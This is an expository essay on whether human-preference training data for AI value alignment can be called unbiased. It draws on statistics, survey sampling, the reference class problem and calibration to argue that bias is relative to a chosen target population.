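# Can training data for learning human values be unbiased?

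## What do people mean when they call training data unbiased?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. For an AI system that should act in line with human values, many of those examples are judgements made by people called annotators, who might pick the better of two answers, rate a reply for politeness, or mark a request as dangerous. The system's later behaviour depends on these judgements, so developers and their critics often ask that the data be unbiased.

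The word "bias" has several meanings, and people seldom say which one they mean. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of the term. They trace the word to the Old French *biais*, a slant. It entered English through the game of bowls, where a ball weighted on one side runs in a curve, which was not considered a fault. The word came to suggest error later, partly through statistics. In 1996, an early study of bias in computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word for systems that discriminate systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others.

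### Statistical bias

The most exact of the meanings comes from statistics. An estimator is a rule for computing a guess from data, such as "take the average of the sample". Its bias is the gap between what the rule would give on average, over many repetitions of the data collection, and the quantity that the statistician wants to know:

$$\text{bias} = E[\text{estimate}] - \text{true quantity}$$

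Here E is the expected value, or long-run average. An estimator is unbiased when the difference is zero. Any single estimate may still be far off, but the errors average out to zero.

Bias can't be calculated until someone specifies the quantity being estimated. Suppose a firm picks annotators at random from a city where 60% of adults prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, compared with 45% in the country as a whole. The share of the sample that prefers bluntness has an expected value of 0.60. With the same data, its bias is zero as an estimate of the city's share and +0.15 as an estimate of the country's.

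Specifying the population does not always settle whether an estimate is unbiased, because the answer can also depend on which quantity is being estimated. For independent draws, the usual sample variance (the one that divides by n − 1) is an unbiased estimator of the population's variance, but its square root is on average too small as an estimate of the population's standard deviation.

Strictly speaking, data cannot have statistical bias. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in a footnote to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that in statistics the word describes an estimator. "Unbiased data" is shorthand for data from a collection procedure that leaves some estimator without bias for some quantity, so the phrase has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies both. Statisticians also don't always want zero bias. They often choose a slightly biased estimator when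 its estimates vary so much less from sample to sample that they are usually closer to the truth.

### Other things the word covers

Much of the confusion about "biased data" comes from failing to distinguish faults in the record from faults in the world. Mitchell and colleagues separate them using the example of a court that wants to predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will commit a crime if released. The training records have sampling bias because they include only defendants whom judges released, since those who stayed in jail had no chance to reoffend. They also have measurement bias because they use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data than it is, and collecting more arrest records will not correct this.

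Mitchell and colleagues argue that a perfect record of crime would be free of statistical bias but still biased in a normative sense, because crime rates reflect objectionable social structures, including the way a society defines crime. This is social bias, and better sampling cannot remove it because the sample is already accurate. Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, gives a parallel example about salaries. A model that learns the "right" pay from historical records will repeat the underpayment of women who are as qualified as their male colleagues. The records alone cannot establish that they are biased, because that judgment requires a view about which differences in pay are wrong.

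In psychology, cognitive biases are systematic errors in human judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described such errors, including the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Annotators bring these habits to their work, and Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, warn that being aware of such biases does not bring control over them. But not everyone agrees that the habits are errors. As Johnson (2024) recounts in *Varieties of Bias*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer held that mental shortcuts often do as well as slower, more deliberate methods. Calling a judgement an error also assumes that there is a right answer, which is much less clear for a question about values, such as "which apology is kinder?", than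 for a factual one, such as "which city is larger?"

Inductive bias differs from the other kinds of bias because every learner needs it. Any finite set of examples fits many general rules, so a learner needs a prior assumption to prefer one. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program could not generalise at all without such assumptions. Johnson illustrates the idea with human vision. A shaded disc on a page could be a bump or a hollow, and people see one or the other because the visual system assumes that light comes from above.

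Inductive bias and statistical bias can move in opposite directions. *How to Shift Bias* shows this in a small model where a learner guesses a yes-or-no value and has a built-in assumption of strength s, between 0 and 1. Let p be the size of the statistical bias when s = 0. If the assumption is correct, the statistical bias shrinks to (1 − s)p. If it is wrong, the bias is (1 − s)p + s. When s = 1, the statistical bias is either 0 or 1, the best or worst possible result, depending on the truth the learner was trying to find.

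### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, propose a definition that could cover all these uses: "bias simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical (such as the true value in a population), legal or moral, and the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the population's share of women. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and how the actual one came about, which can't be determined from the percentages alone.

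Their example for training data is a self-driving car that has learned only from driving in Pittsburgh. It may have no bias relative to the statistics of Pittsburgh but a lot relative to those of the whole United States, where its makers intend to sell it. A less obvious case is an algorithm that will help to allocate healthcare and so influence the population it makes predictions about. If the present distribution is unjust, a developer might deliberately use statistically biased training data, which reflect the distribution society ought to have, to make the system unbiased by a moral standard.

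Legal standards for bias can differ from statistical ones. Schwartz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that US enforcement agencies use, which generally treats a hiring rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A program that hires 30% of male applicants and 27% of female applicants passes, because the female rate is nine-tenths of the male rate, even though the two are not equal. The law may also forbid the use of a variable that would make predictions more accurate. A developer then has to deviate from either the legal or the statistical standard. Danks and London remark that in such a case it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means, since the word suggests an end-state that nobody can reach.

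Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, adopt this account, add that the deviation must be systematic, and apply it to software that predicts which students will succeed. A university must first define success, which could mean grades, salary after graduation, or the respect of fellow students. If it chooses grades, it must also choose which year's grades to predict. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, an admissions model that predicts first-year grades may count against them where one that predicts second-year grades would not. If the university instead used the first-year model to decide who gets extra support, the disparity might work in their favour. They note that the same code could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

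The account is very broad, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) counts as both a strength and a weakness. In an example from Johnson, somebody who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard, but nobody would call it a bias. The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a narrower version, in which bias in the critical sense is a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm. According to a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, there is also an innocuous sense for things like coins and dice, although Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this second sense.

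The word "genuine" is the important one for training data. Johnson points out that Kelly's account explains why people quarrel so stubbornly over bias, because each side judges the other by the norms it takes to be genuine. Two people could agree about every entry in a dataset and how it got there, and still disagree about whether the dataset is biased.

### How human choices become training

Most of these arguments about AI and values concern preference datasets, which are collections of human comparisons or ratings of a model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. They give a prompt to that model, or to several models, and collect two responses, and an annotator chooses between them. In one real example, two models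 were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer.

Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

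If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If a scores one point more than b, it is about 0.73, and if a scores three points more, it is about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable.

In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the language model until it tends to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Some newer methods, most famously direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

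The statistical definition applies to this procedure once someone has defined r. The fitted score is an estimate, and its bias is its expected value minus the true score. But nobody observes the true score independently of the choices. In the South African president example, one can at least look up the answer. When the prompt is about how frankly to discuss an illness, r might stand for what this annotator liked, what most patients would like, or what would do the patient good, and the formula is the same for all three.

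### The absolute and the relative reading

A target is the quantity that data are meant to estimate. Choosing one means choosing a population (whom or what the data are about), a construct (the property, such as helpfulness, that nobody can observe directly) and, where people differ, a rule for combining their answers. On the absolute reading of "unbiased", data can be unbiased in themselves, before anyone has chosen a target. On the relative reading, calling data unbiased is an incomplete claim until someone specifies the target they are evidence about.

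The absolute reading has some support, because some faults spoil a dataset for nearly any purpose. If annotators clicked at random to finish early, for example, their answers are useless except perhaps for studying careless annotators. Establishing the reading in full would require a property of data that guaranteed unbiased estimates whatever the target. Alternatively, there might be one target that is correct for everybody, though it would still be a target even if nobody chose it. People who believe in facts about value may well think there is one, and Kelly's genuine norms leave room for it.

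The Pittsburgh car seems to count against the absolute reading, because the same data are biased relative to one reasonable target and unbiased relative to another. Zhao (2026), in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, adds that philosophers of data largely reject the idea that data have essential features which every analysis preserves. Being free of bias in itself would presumably have to be such a feature. Zhao also sees a tension between the philosophers' view and the common claim that social bias passes from data into algorithms however hard people try to remove it. A defender of the relative reading needs to explain why the bias persists, and the reason may be that the moral standard stays the same while engineers change everything else.

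The relative reading has the advantage of making accusations of bias checkable, at least where the target can be measured independently. But it may be too easy to satisfy. Every dataset is unbiased about something, if only about what a particular group of people clicked on a particular day under particular instructions, so a firm could meet any demand for unbiased data by redescribing its target to fit the data it already had. The reading therefore needs a separate account of which targets are worth having. It would face a more serious problem if nobody could state a target for human values precisely enough to compare an estimate with it, or if nothing determined the reference class for predictions about one person, meaning the group whose observed frequencies supply the probability.

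Some critics would rather drop the word "bias". *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) endorses Hampton's argument that the word makes an unfair model look like an accident and takes responsibility away from whoever built the algorithm or the dataset. Hampton prefers "oppression". Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports a related complaint that such an abstract term makes racism or misogyny in a working system more palatable. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, want researchers to examine the power relations behind datasets instead. Ghosh and Wilson would keep the word but separate it from "harm". They argue that a bias is like an opinion and nobody can eliminate it from data, whereas harm happens to particular people.

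The case for dropping the word would be strong if writers could always replace it with a plainer description and lose nothing. The 155 papers without a definition suggest that they often could. The case is weaker where someone has named a target. When the firm with annotators from a single city learns that its estimate for the country is 15 percentage points too high, it needs a name for that gap, and neither "power" nor "oppression" describes it.

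## Unbiased with respect to which population?

A company asks its annotators whether a certain output of a model is acceptable. Of the annotators, 70% belong to group X, where 80% of people approve of the output, and 30% belong to group Y, where 30% approve. If the annotators from each group answer as the rest of their group would, the approval rate in the raw data will be, on average,

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

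If the company wants to know what people think in a country where X and Y are equally large, it gives the two groups equal weight and gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. For a country where only 10% of people belong to X, it gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

The annotators' answers are the same in all of these calculations. Each figure is an unbiased estimate for one population and a biased one for the others. 65% is right for a population that is 70% X, but 10 percentage points too high for the evenly split country and 30 points too high for the country that is mostly Y. A majority approves of the output only if more than 40% of the population is X, so most people in the evenly split country approve and most people in the mostly Y country don't. A developer deciding whether to train the model towards such outputs therefore has to choose a target population before anyone can say whether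 the sample is biased.

### Reweighting and its limits

Survey statisticians call this correction post-stratification. Each answer gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the sample. For the evenly split country the weights are 0.71 for X and 1.67 for Y, and for the country that is mostly Y they are 0.14 and 3.

Ordinary surveys depend on weights like these. NHANES, a US health survey, deliberately oversamples older adults. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the diabetes rate among 5,843 participants was 14.9% in the raw data and 12.1% after weighting to the national population.

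Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tried the method on annotators. They simulated a population in which half the people are quicker than the other half to call a tweet offensive. They trained some language models on data with two annotations from the slower half for every one from the quicker half, and others on the same data after duplicating the quicker half's annotations to restore the balance. The unbalanced data moved the models' predicted probabilities away from the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive, and duplicating largely corrected this. A standard accuracy score barely differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the annotators didn't match the population. For hate speech, which was rarer in the tweets, duplicating didn't clearly improve the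 results except on the most disputed cases.

Reweighting also reduces precision. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measure the loss with the design effect, the sum over groups of q²/p, where q is a group's share of the population and p its share of the sample. In the example above, the design effect is 1.19 for the evenly split country and 2.71 for the other. A thousand annotators therefore give about as much precision as 840 randomly chosen people in the first country and 370 in the second. If the sample contains nobody from a group, reweighting can't correct for their absence.

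More seriously, weights correct only for the characteristics someone thought to include. Suppose the members of Y who sign up for annotation work are more tolerant than other members of Y. Then the 30% figure for Y is wrong, and so is every reweighted total that uses it. This is a realistic worry because, as Eckman and colleagues point out, training judgements often come from crowdworkers and other convenience samples.

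### Why a larger sample does not help

It is tempting to think that enough data will wash the problem out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that explains why it won't. Take a population of N people, of whom a share f end up in the data. Then

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

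The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and giving a certain answer. It is positive if people who approve are more likely to be in the data than people who don't. Meng treats it as the measure of data quality. The square root measures data quantity. It is about 10 when the data include 1% of the population, 1 when they include half, and zero when they include everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers, which is zero if everybody agrees and at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

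The formula is only algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the data. The error of a sample average equals the covariance between inclusion and answer, divided by f. The three terms come from writing that covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, where the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1 − f)).

Suppose the evenly split country has 10 million people and the company has 1,000 annotators in its usual 70–30 mix. The quantity term is about 100 and σ is about 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.002 accounts for the whole 10-point error. If the company recruits 100,000 annotators in the same way, the quantity term falls to about 10, but the correlation rises to 0.02 and the error is still 10 points. The usual margin of error around the 65% shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, so the company is now much more certain of a wrong number, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

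Random selection avoids this because only chance can then move ρ away from zero. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, roughly 0.0003 in this country, regardless of how many people the company samples. A larger sample then shrinks the quantity term, and no other term grows to offset this. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) even calls data quality the only one of the three terms that an analyst can control.

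The correlations in actual surveys are small but can greatly reduce accuracy. For people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey whose 60,000 respondents were chosen to resemble US adults in characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still less likely to be in it, with a ρ of −0.0030 after adjustment for turnout, and the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as 19 randomly chosen ones would have. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* shows a similar problem in India by comparing two surveys with the official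 register. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 overstated first-dose coverage by 37 points on average, while the one with 2,700 overstated it by 14.

In both cases, an election or a register later provided a true figure to check against. Meng notes that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample itself, because it has no data on the people outside it. No election or register shows whether most people would find an answer helpful, so a developer has to control selection beforehand or borrow an estimate of ρ from a similar study. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are accurate, so it doesn't account for annotators who misreport what they think.

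### What "representative" means

A company that wanted to fix its sample would probably ask for "representative" annotators, but Chasalow and Levy (2021) show in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that this word is about as ambiguous as "unbiased". It can mean typical of a group, proportionate to a population, or broad enough to include every kind of member, and sometimes it expresses little more than approval of the data.

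The history they trace begins with the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed replacing full counts with a partial survey that would be an "approximate miniature" of the population. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. He found it hard to define a generally representative sample but thought he could define a representative method. On the modern understanding, such a method gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. It can yield accurate estimates even when the sample is quite lopsided, as the one in NHANES is.

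No sample can match a population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a committee tries to assemble a congress of all humanity. One delegate might represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans and men with red beards, and the only adequate congress turns out to be the world itself. So somebody has to decide which characteristics count, and a sample's score can depend heavily on that decision. Hadfield and Konya's index runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely a sample's proportions match a population's. Global Dialogues, a survey of public attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people in each wave, scores 0.99 for gender, 0.60 for country, and 0.34 for country, gender and age combined. A sample that small could score at most about 0.79 on the combined measure. The index gives every person in the world equal weight, which Hadfield and Konya acknowledge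 is a normative choice. They think a survey on AI governance could reasonably weight countries by their AI capability instead.

The choice of characteristics can also carry prejudice. In *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study, Robert and Helen Lynd called Muncie, Indiana, as representative as possible of American life. They had picked it partly because it had few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results, yet reviewers praised the book as unbiased.

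The most important distinction for machine learning is probably between reflection and coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) draw in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. A sample reflects a population if it has the same proportions. It covers the population if it includes the full variety of its members, whatever the proportions. Coverage was by far the more common idea in the 140 conference papers they read, all of which introduced new datasets. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to reflection. At the other, 84% appealed to coverage and 31% to reflection.

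They also compared the two in an experiment with US census data, predicting the logarithm of people's incomes from age, education, hours worked and other characteristics. Each training sample contained about 31,000 Californians. The miniature matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, while the coverage sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. The miniature did better on other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. The coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico). It also gave smaller gaps between the predictions for White people and for Native American people, who make up under 1% of the California data.

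The miniature suits somebody whose target population is California, and coverage helps protect somebody who doesn't know where the model will be used, so neither sample is the unbiased one. But coverage alone isn't enough to tell us what any population thinks. If the company in the opening example recruited X and Y equally for the sake of variety, its raw approval rate would be 55% in every country.

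### Is there a true distribution behind the data?

Machine-learning theory seems to offer a way to avoid choosing a population. Textbooks usually treat data points as draws from a "data-generating distribution", a fixed set of true probabilities that would go on producing such data indefinitely. If human judgements had such a distribution, a dataset would be unbiased when it accurately represented that distribution, and the absolute reading would have a good foundation.

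Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no true probability distribution exists for data about people. If we define it as the frequencies in the whole population, including everyone the data missed, it depends on which population and period we choose. Suppose three people among millions share a detailed financial profile, with high income and everything else in their favour, and two of them happen to default on a loan. The "true" probability of default for that profile would be two-thirds, and it would change as soon as a fourth such person came along. No sensible bank would want a model to learn that probability. The theory also usually assumes that the same cases can come up again, like balls returned to an urn after each draw, but the events a model learned from are over by the time anyone uses it.

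Their test used census data on income from the four largest US states. They trained pairs of models to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold. They trained one model in each pair on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, then applied both to people in the 2018 data. When the models were well tuned, the two predictions differed by at least 10% for about 10% of people. Accuracy was nearly the same for both training periods, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

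This does not by itself show that there is no true distribution. Someone who believes in one could reply that incomes changed between 2014 and 2017, or that two models with different amounts of data would disagree by chance even if both were estimating the same thing. Höltgen and Williamson answer the point about change by saying that when each probability is based on two or three people, a "shift" between distributions could be almost anything, so the idea explains very little. That seems right for detailed profiles but less convincing for broad groups with thousands of members, where the frequencies are often stable. Either way, the test shows that a developer can make a consequential choice of population that the usual measure of success does not reveal.

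They also need to explain why machine learning works at all if there is no distribution to learn. Their answer is a theorem about a finite set of people. Draw l of them for training, leave at least as many over, and consider every rule a learner might adopt from a class whose flexibility is h (its "VC dimension"). The share of possible draws in which some rule's error rate on the remaining people differs from its error rate in training by more than ε is below

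$$9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\epsilon^2 l/4}$$

For a rule that sets one cut-off on a single measurement, such as age, h is 1. With 10,000 people in training, fewer than three draws in a million would then give a gap of more than 10 percentage points. The theorem counts possible draws without assuming how probable each one is. It therefore can't show that the actual sample isn't one of the few with a large gap, and volunteers or recruiters may have made the selection very uneven. Ruling that out requires random selection, or an argument that selection was unrelated to the answers, which is the relationship Meng's ρ measures.

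The argument applies only partly to preference data. Höltgen and Williamson direct it at data in which each point represents a person, and they note in a footnote that many languages may be stable enough for the usual assumption to be harmless. Preference data falls between these cases because it consists of people's judgements about text. Standards of grammar may stay the same for decades, but views on how bluntly to discuss a diagnosis will probably change sooner.

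### A listed population

Survey statisticians could accept nearly all of this and reply that they never needed a true distribution. Their standard set-up, as *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026) describes it, has a finite population of N units, a quantity to estimate, such as the total of their answers, and a sampling design that gives every unit a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate weights each sampled person's answer by one divided by their chance of selection. Someone with a 1-in-100 chance counts for 100 people if selected and for none otherwise, so averaged over all possible samples, they contribute their own answer exactly once. The same holds for everyone in the population, so the expected value of the estimate is the true total. This works whatever the answers are, because the only randomness is in which people the statistician selects.

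This is a good reply because it shows that "unbiased" can have an exact meaning for data about people and that there is a method for getting unbiased data. That should count against critics who would rather drop the word. Höltgen and Williamson themselves recommend thinking in terms of finite populations.

This method needs a list of the population, known chances of selection and people who respond, all of which are hard to get. No complete list of the world's population exists, as Hadfield and Konya observe, and fewer and fewer people respond to official surveys. When the chances of selection are unknown, the standard methods don't apply directly, and most corrections rely on population figures from other sources, according to *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes software for such cases. Meng is pessimistic about how much weighting can help when statisticians have to guess the chances, because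 a small error for someone with a very low chance can badly distort the estimate.

Change over time is a harder problem, because nobody can list next year's users. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) generalizes from an earlier survey population to a later one by treating each finite population as a sample from an underlying distribution. Any claim about the future therefore brings back the distribution that Höltgen and Williamson object to, but as an explicit assumption that people can dispute. Chasalow and Levy describe such a dispute from the 1880s, when US life insurers paid Black customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium and cited mortality figures drawn partly from the 1870 census. A better sample could have helped with activists' objection that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent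 the future, but not with their argument that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed.

If we accept the reply from survey statistics, the relative reading is still right about the main point, since the procedure starts from a list that somebody has chosen. The reply also helps with the worry that a firm could redescribe its target to fit its data. A firm that has to write down the population and the chances of selection before collecting any data can't later claim that its target was really a population that is 70% X.

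Random selection also gives some support to the absolute reading. Selecting people at random from a list keeps Meng's ρ small for every question at once, so the company could ask the same panel about politeness, medical advice or any other topic without introducing new selection bias. That is about as close as data can come to being unbiased in themselves, and it holds only for the people on the list. The company could list its present users, the adults of one country, or everyone affected by the model's answers, whether or not they use it. It could draw a flawless random sample from each list and get three different approval rates.

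## Does the reference class problem leave "unbiased" undefined for individuals?

A random sample from a list can give an unbiased estimate of how many people on the list approve of an answer. But a deployed model answers one user at a time, and a developer may want to know how likely that user is to approve. Suppose she belongs to group X, where 80% approve, and is also over 60, an age group in which 40% approve. Both figures could come from flawless random samples, but they can't both be her probability. Collecting more answers from either group would make the figures more precise without settling how likely she is to approve.

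John Venn described the reference class problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach, who named it, wrote in 1949 that an individual may belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell an example by the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

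Doctors face the same difficulty. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, describe a comparison of three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. The scores, which can help doctors decide who should take aspirin, use similar risk factors but come from different datasets. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

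People used to regard this as a problem only for frequentists, who identify probability with relative frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it arises for every major interpretation of probability. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, so the probability depends on how someone divides the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the support that some evidence gives to a statement, so it depends on the evidence. For propensity theorists, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and Alfred's visit to the rodeo is an instance of many set-ups. For subjectivists, it is a degree of belief, but if they want beliefs to match frequencies, they have to specify which frequencies.

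Some versions of these theories escape the reference class problem, such as a subjectivism that permits any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls them "no-theory theories" because they don't make clear why probability should guide decisions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly objects to a proposal in medicine to interpret a patient's probability as a degree of belief, because this doesn't help a doctor work out what the probability should be.

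Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is whether Alfred has one true probability of having sneaked in, and if so what makes it true. The epistemological problem is which reference class to use when making a decision about him. Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem goes away if we treat all probability as conditional. On this view, there is a probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, but there is no unconditional probability that he will. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

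His solution to the metaphysical problem closely resembles the relative reading of "unbiased". Like "unbiased data", "John Smith's probability" is incomplete until someone says what it is relative to. Even that condition may not determine a single number. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that two mortality tables can give different figures for consumptive Englishmen aged 50.

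### Emily's score

Many writers on fairness have hoped that a property called calibration would make scores trustworthy for individuals. Let s be the score, between 0 and 1, that an algorithm gives a person, and let Y be 1 if the predicted outcome happens to that person and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are calibrated if, for every score r,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = r) = r$$

So 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome. The scores are calibrated within groups if the same holds in every group d from some chosen collection:

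$$P(Y = 1 \mid s = r,\ \text{group} = d) = r$$

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) places kinds of calibration on a single scale, according to how much information they condition on. Conditioning on the score alone gives ordinary calibration, adding a characteristic such as sex gives calibration within groups, and adding all the model's inputs gives individual calibration.

The philosopher Brian Hedden and others say calibration within groups is appealing because it makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. If a 0.8 corresponded to a 90% risk for men and a 70% risk for women, a judge who took the scores at face value would be wrong about both. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) similarly says that when a score is perfectly calibrated for each group, group membership adds no information once the score is known.

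*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that calibration can't guarantee this, because real people belong to many groups at once. In Hu's example, an algorithm scores people out of ten. Everyone in the table has an 8, and each row contains the same number of people.

| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
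| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The four rows for Black people average 80%, and so do the four for white people, so the algorithm is calibrated by race. It is also calibrated by age, and by race and age combined. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

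Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score of 8 implies a probability of 80% if we consider her as a white person, 80% as a 20-year-old, 67.5% as a woman and 70% as all three. The algorithm's calibration by race doesn't show that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's unless race is the right reference class for everyone with a score. If it were, learning someone's age or sex could never be a reason to change the estimate, which is very hard to believe.

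Hu also thinks that calibration reassures people only in an odd situation, where they know that the chosen groups include the right class for each person but have no method for finding that class. If they could find it, they could look up each person's probability directly and wouldn't need the reassurance.

Adding more groups to the collection can't fully solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor, which gives a 1 to everyone who will have the outcome and a 0 to everyone else, is calibrated in every group. Any other algorithm is miscalibrated in some group. For example, the people who get a score of 0.8 but never have the outcome form a group whose actual rate is zero.

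This proof is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody could pick out that group in advance. A 50% forecast for a fair coin is also miscalibrated for one group, the tosses that came up heads, where the rate of heads is 100%. Miscalibration in some group is therefore not a fault in itself. Emily's case is more troubling because race, age and sex are ordinary characteristics that anyone could have checked.

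### Narrower classes and more evidence

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which gives 70% for Emily. Thorn, in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, observes that people usually take this preference for granted, and defends it. Hu's table shows why it is attractive. A common measure of forecast accuracy is squared error, the average of (prediction − outcome)². Predicting 80% for everyone gives an error of 0.16. Using the separate rates for men and women lowers it to 0.144, and using the rate in each row lowers it to 0.138. If we know the frequencies exactly, dividing a class never increases the average error.

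In practice we have to estimate these rates, and narrower classes give us less data. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million classes, most of which will be nearly empty in any dataset. If the data contained only 25 people like Emily, the 70% would have a margin of error of about 18 points, and the rate for all women could easily be the better guide. Alfred is the only member of his narrowest class. Reichenbach thought the only course in such cases was to collect more information about the overlap between the classes.

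Narrowing the class doesn't bring us steadily closer to an answer. Emily's figure is 80% among everyone with an 8, 67.5% among women, 65% among white women and 70% among white women of 20, and this sequence doesn't show how a fourth characteristic would change it. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wanted reference classes so uniform that no further division would change the rate. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data.

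Rudolf Carnap recommended using one's total evidence, which works surprisingly well for Alfred. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so at least one of them must have been both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he must have paid. Anyone who had chosen a single class and used its rate would have missed this.

Total evidence rarely settles a case so neatly, and it makes a probability relative to what someone knows. Hájek thinks neither Reichenbach's rule nor Carnap's is likely to work. Hu mentions the serious obstacles to choosing the narrowest class, and her main answer to Carnap is that anyone who could apply his rule successfully would not need calibration. That is a fair reply to people who defend calibration, but it doesn't count against using total evidence to make predictions.

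### Fairness to groups only

A defender of calibration could say that it is a claim only about groups. If scores are calibrated by sex, a man and a woman drawn at random from those with the same score have the same expected probability of the outcome. Hu replies that the algorithm scores individuals, some of whom are women, and that there are no "woman scores". She thinks it is little comfort to any of these women that the average woman's score is accurate.

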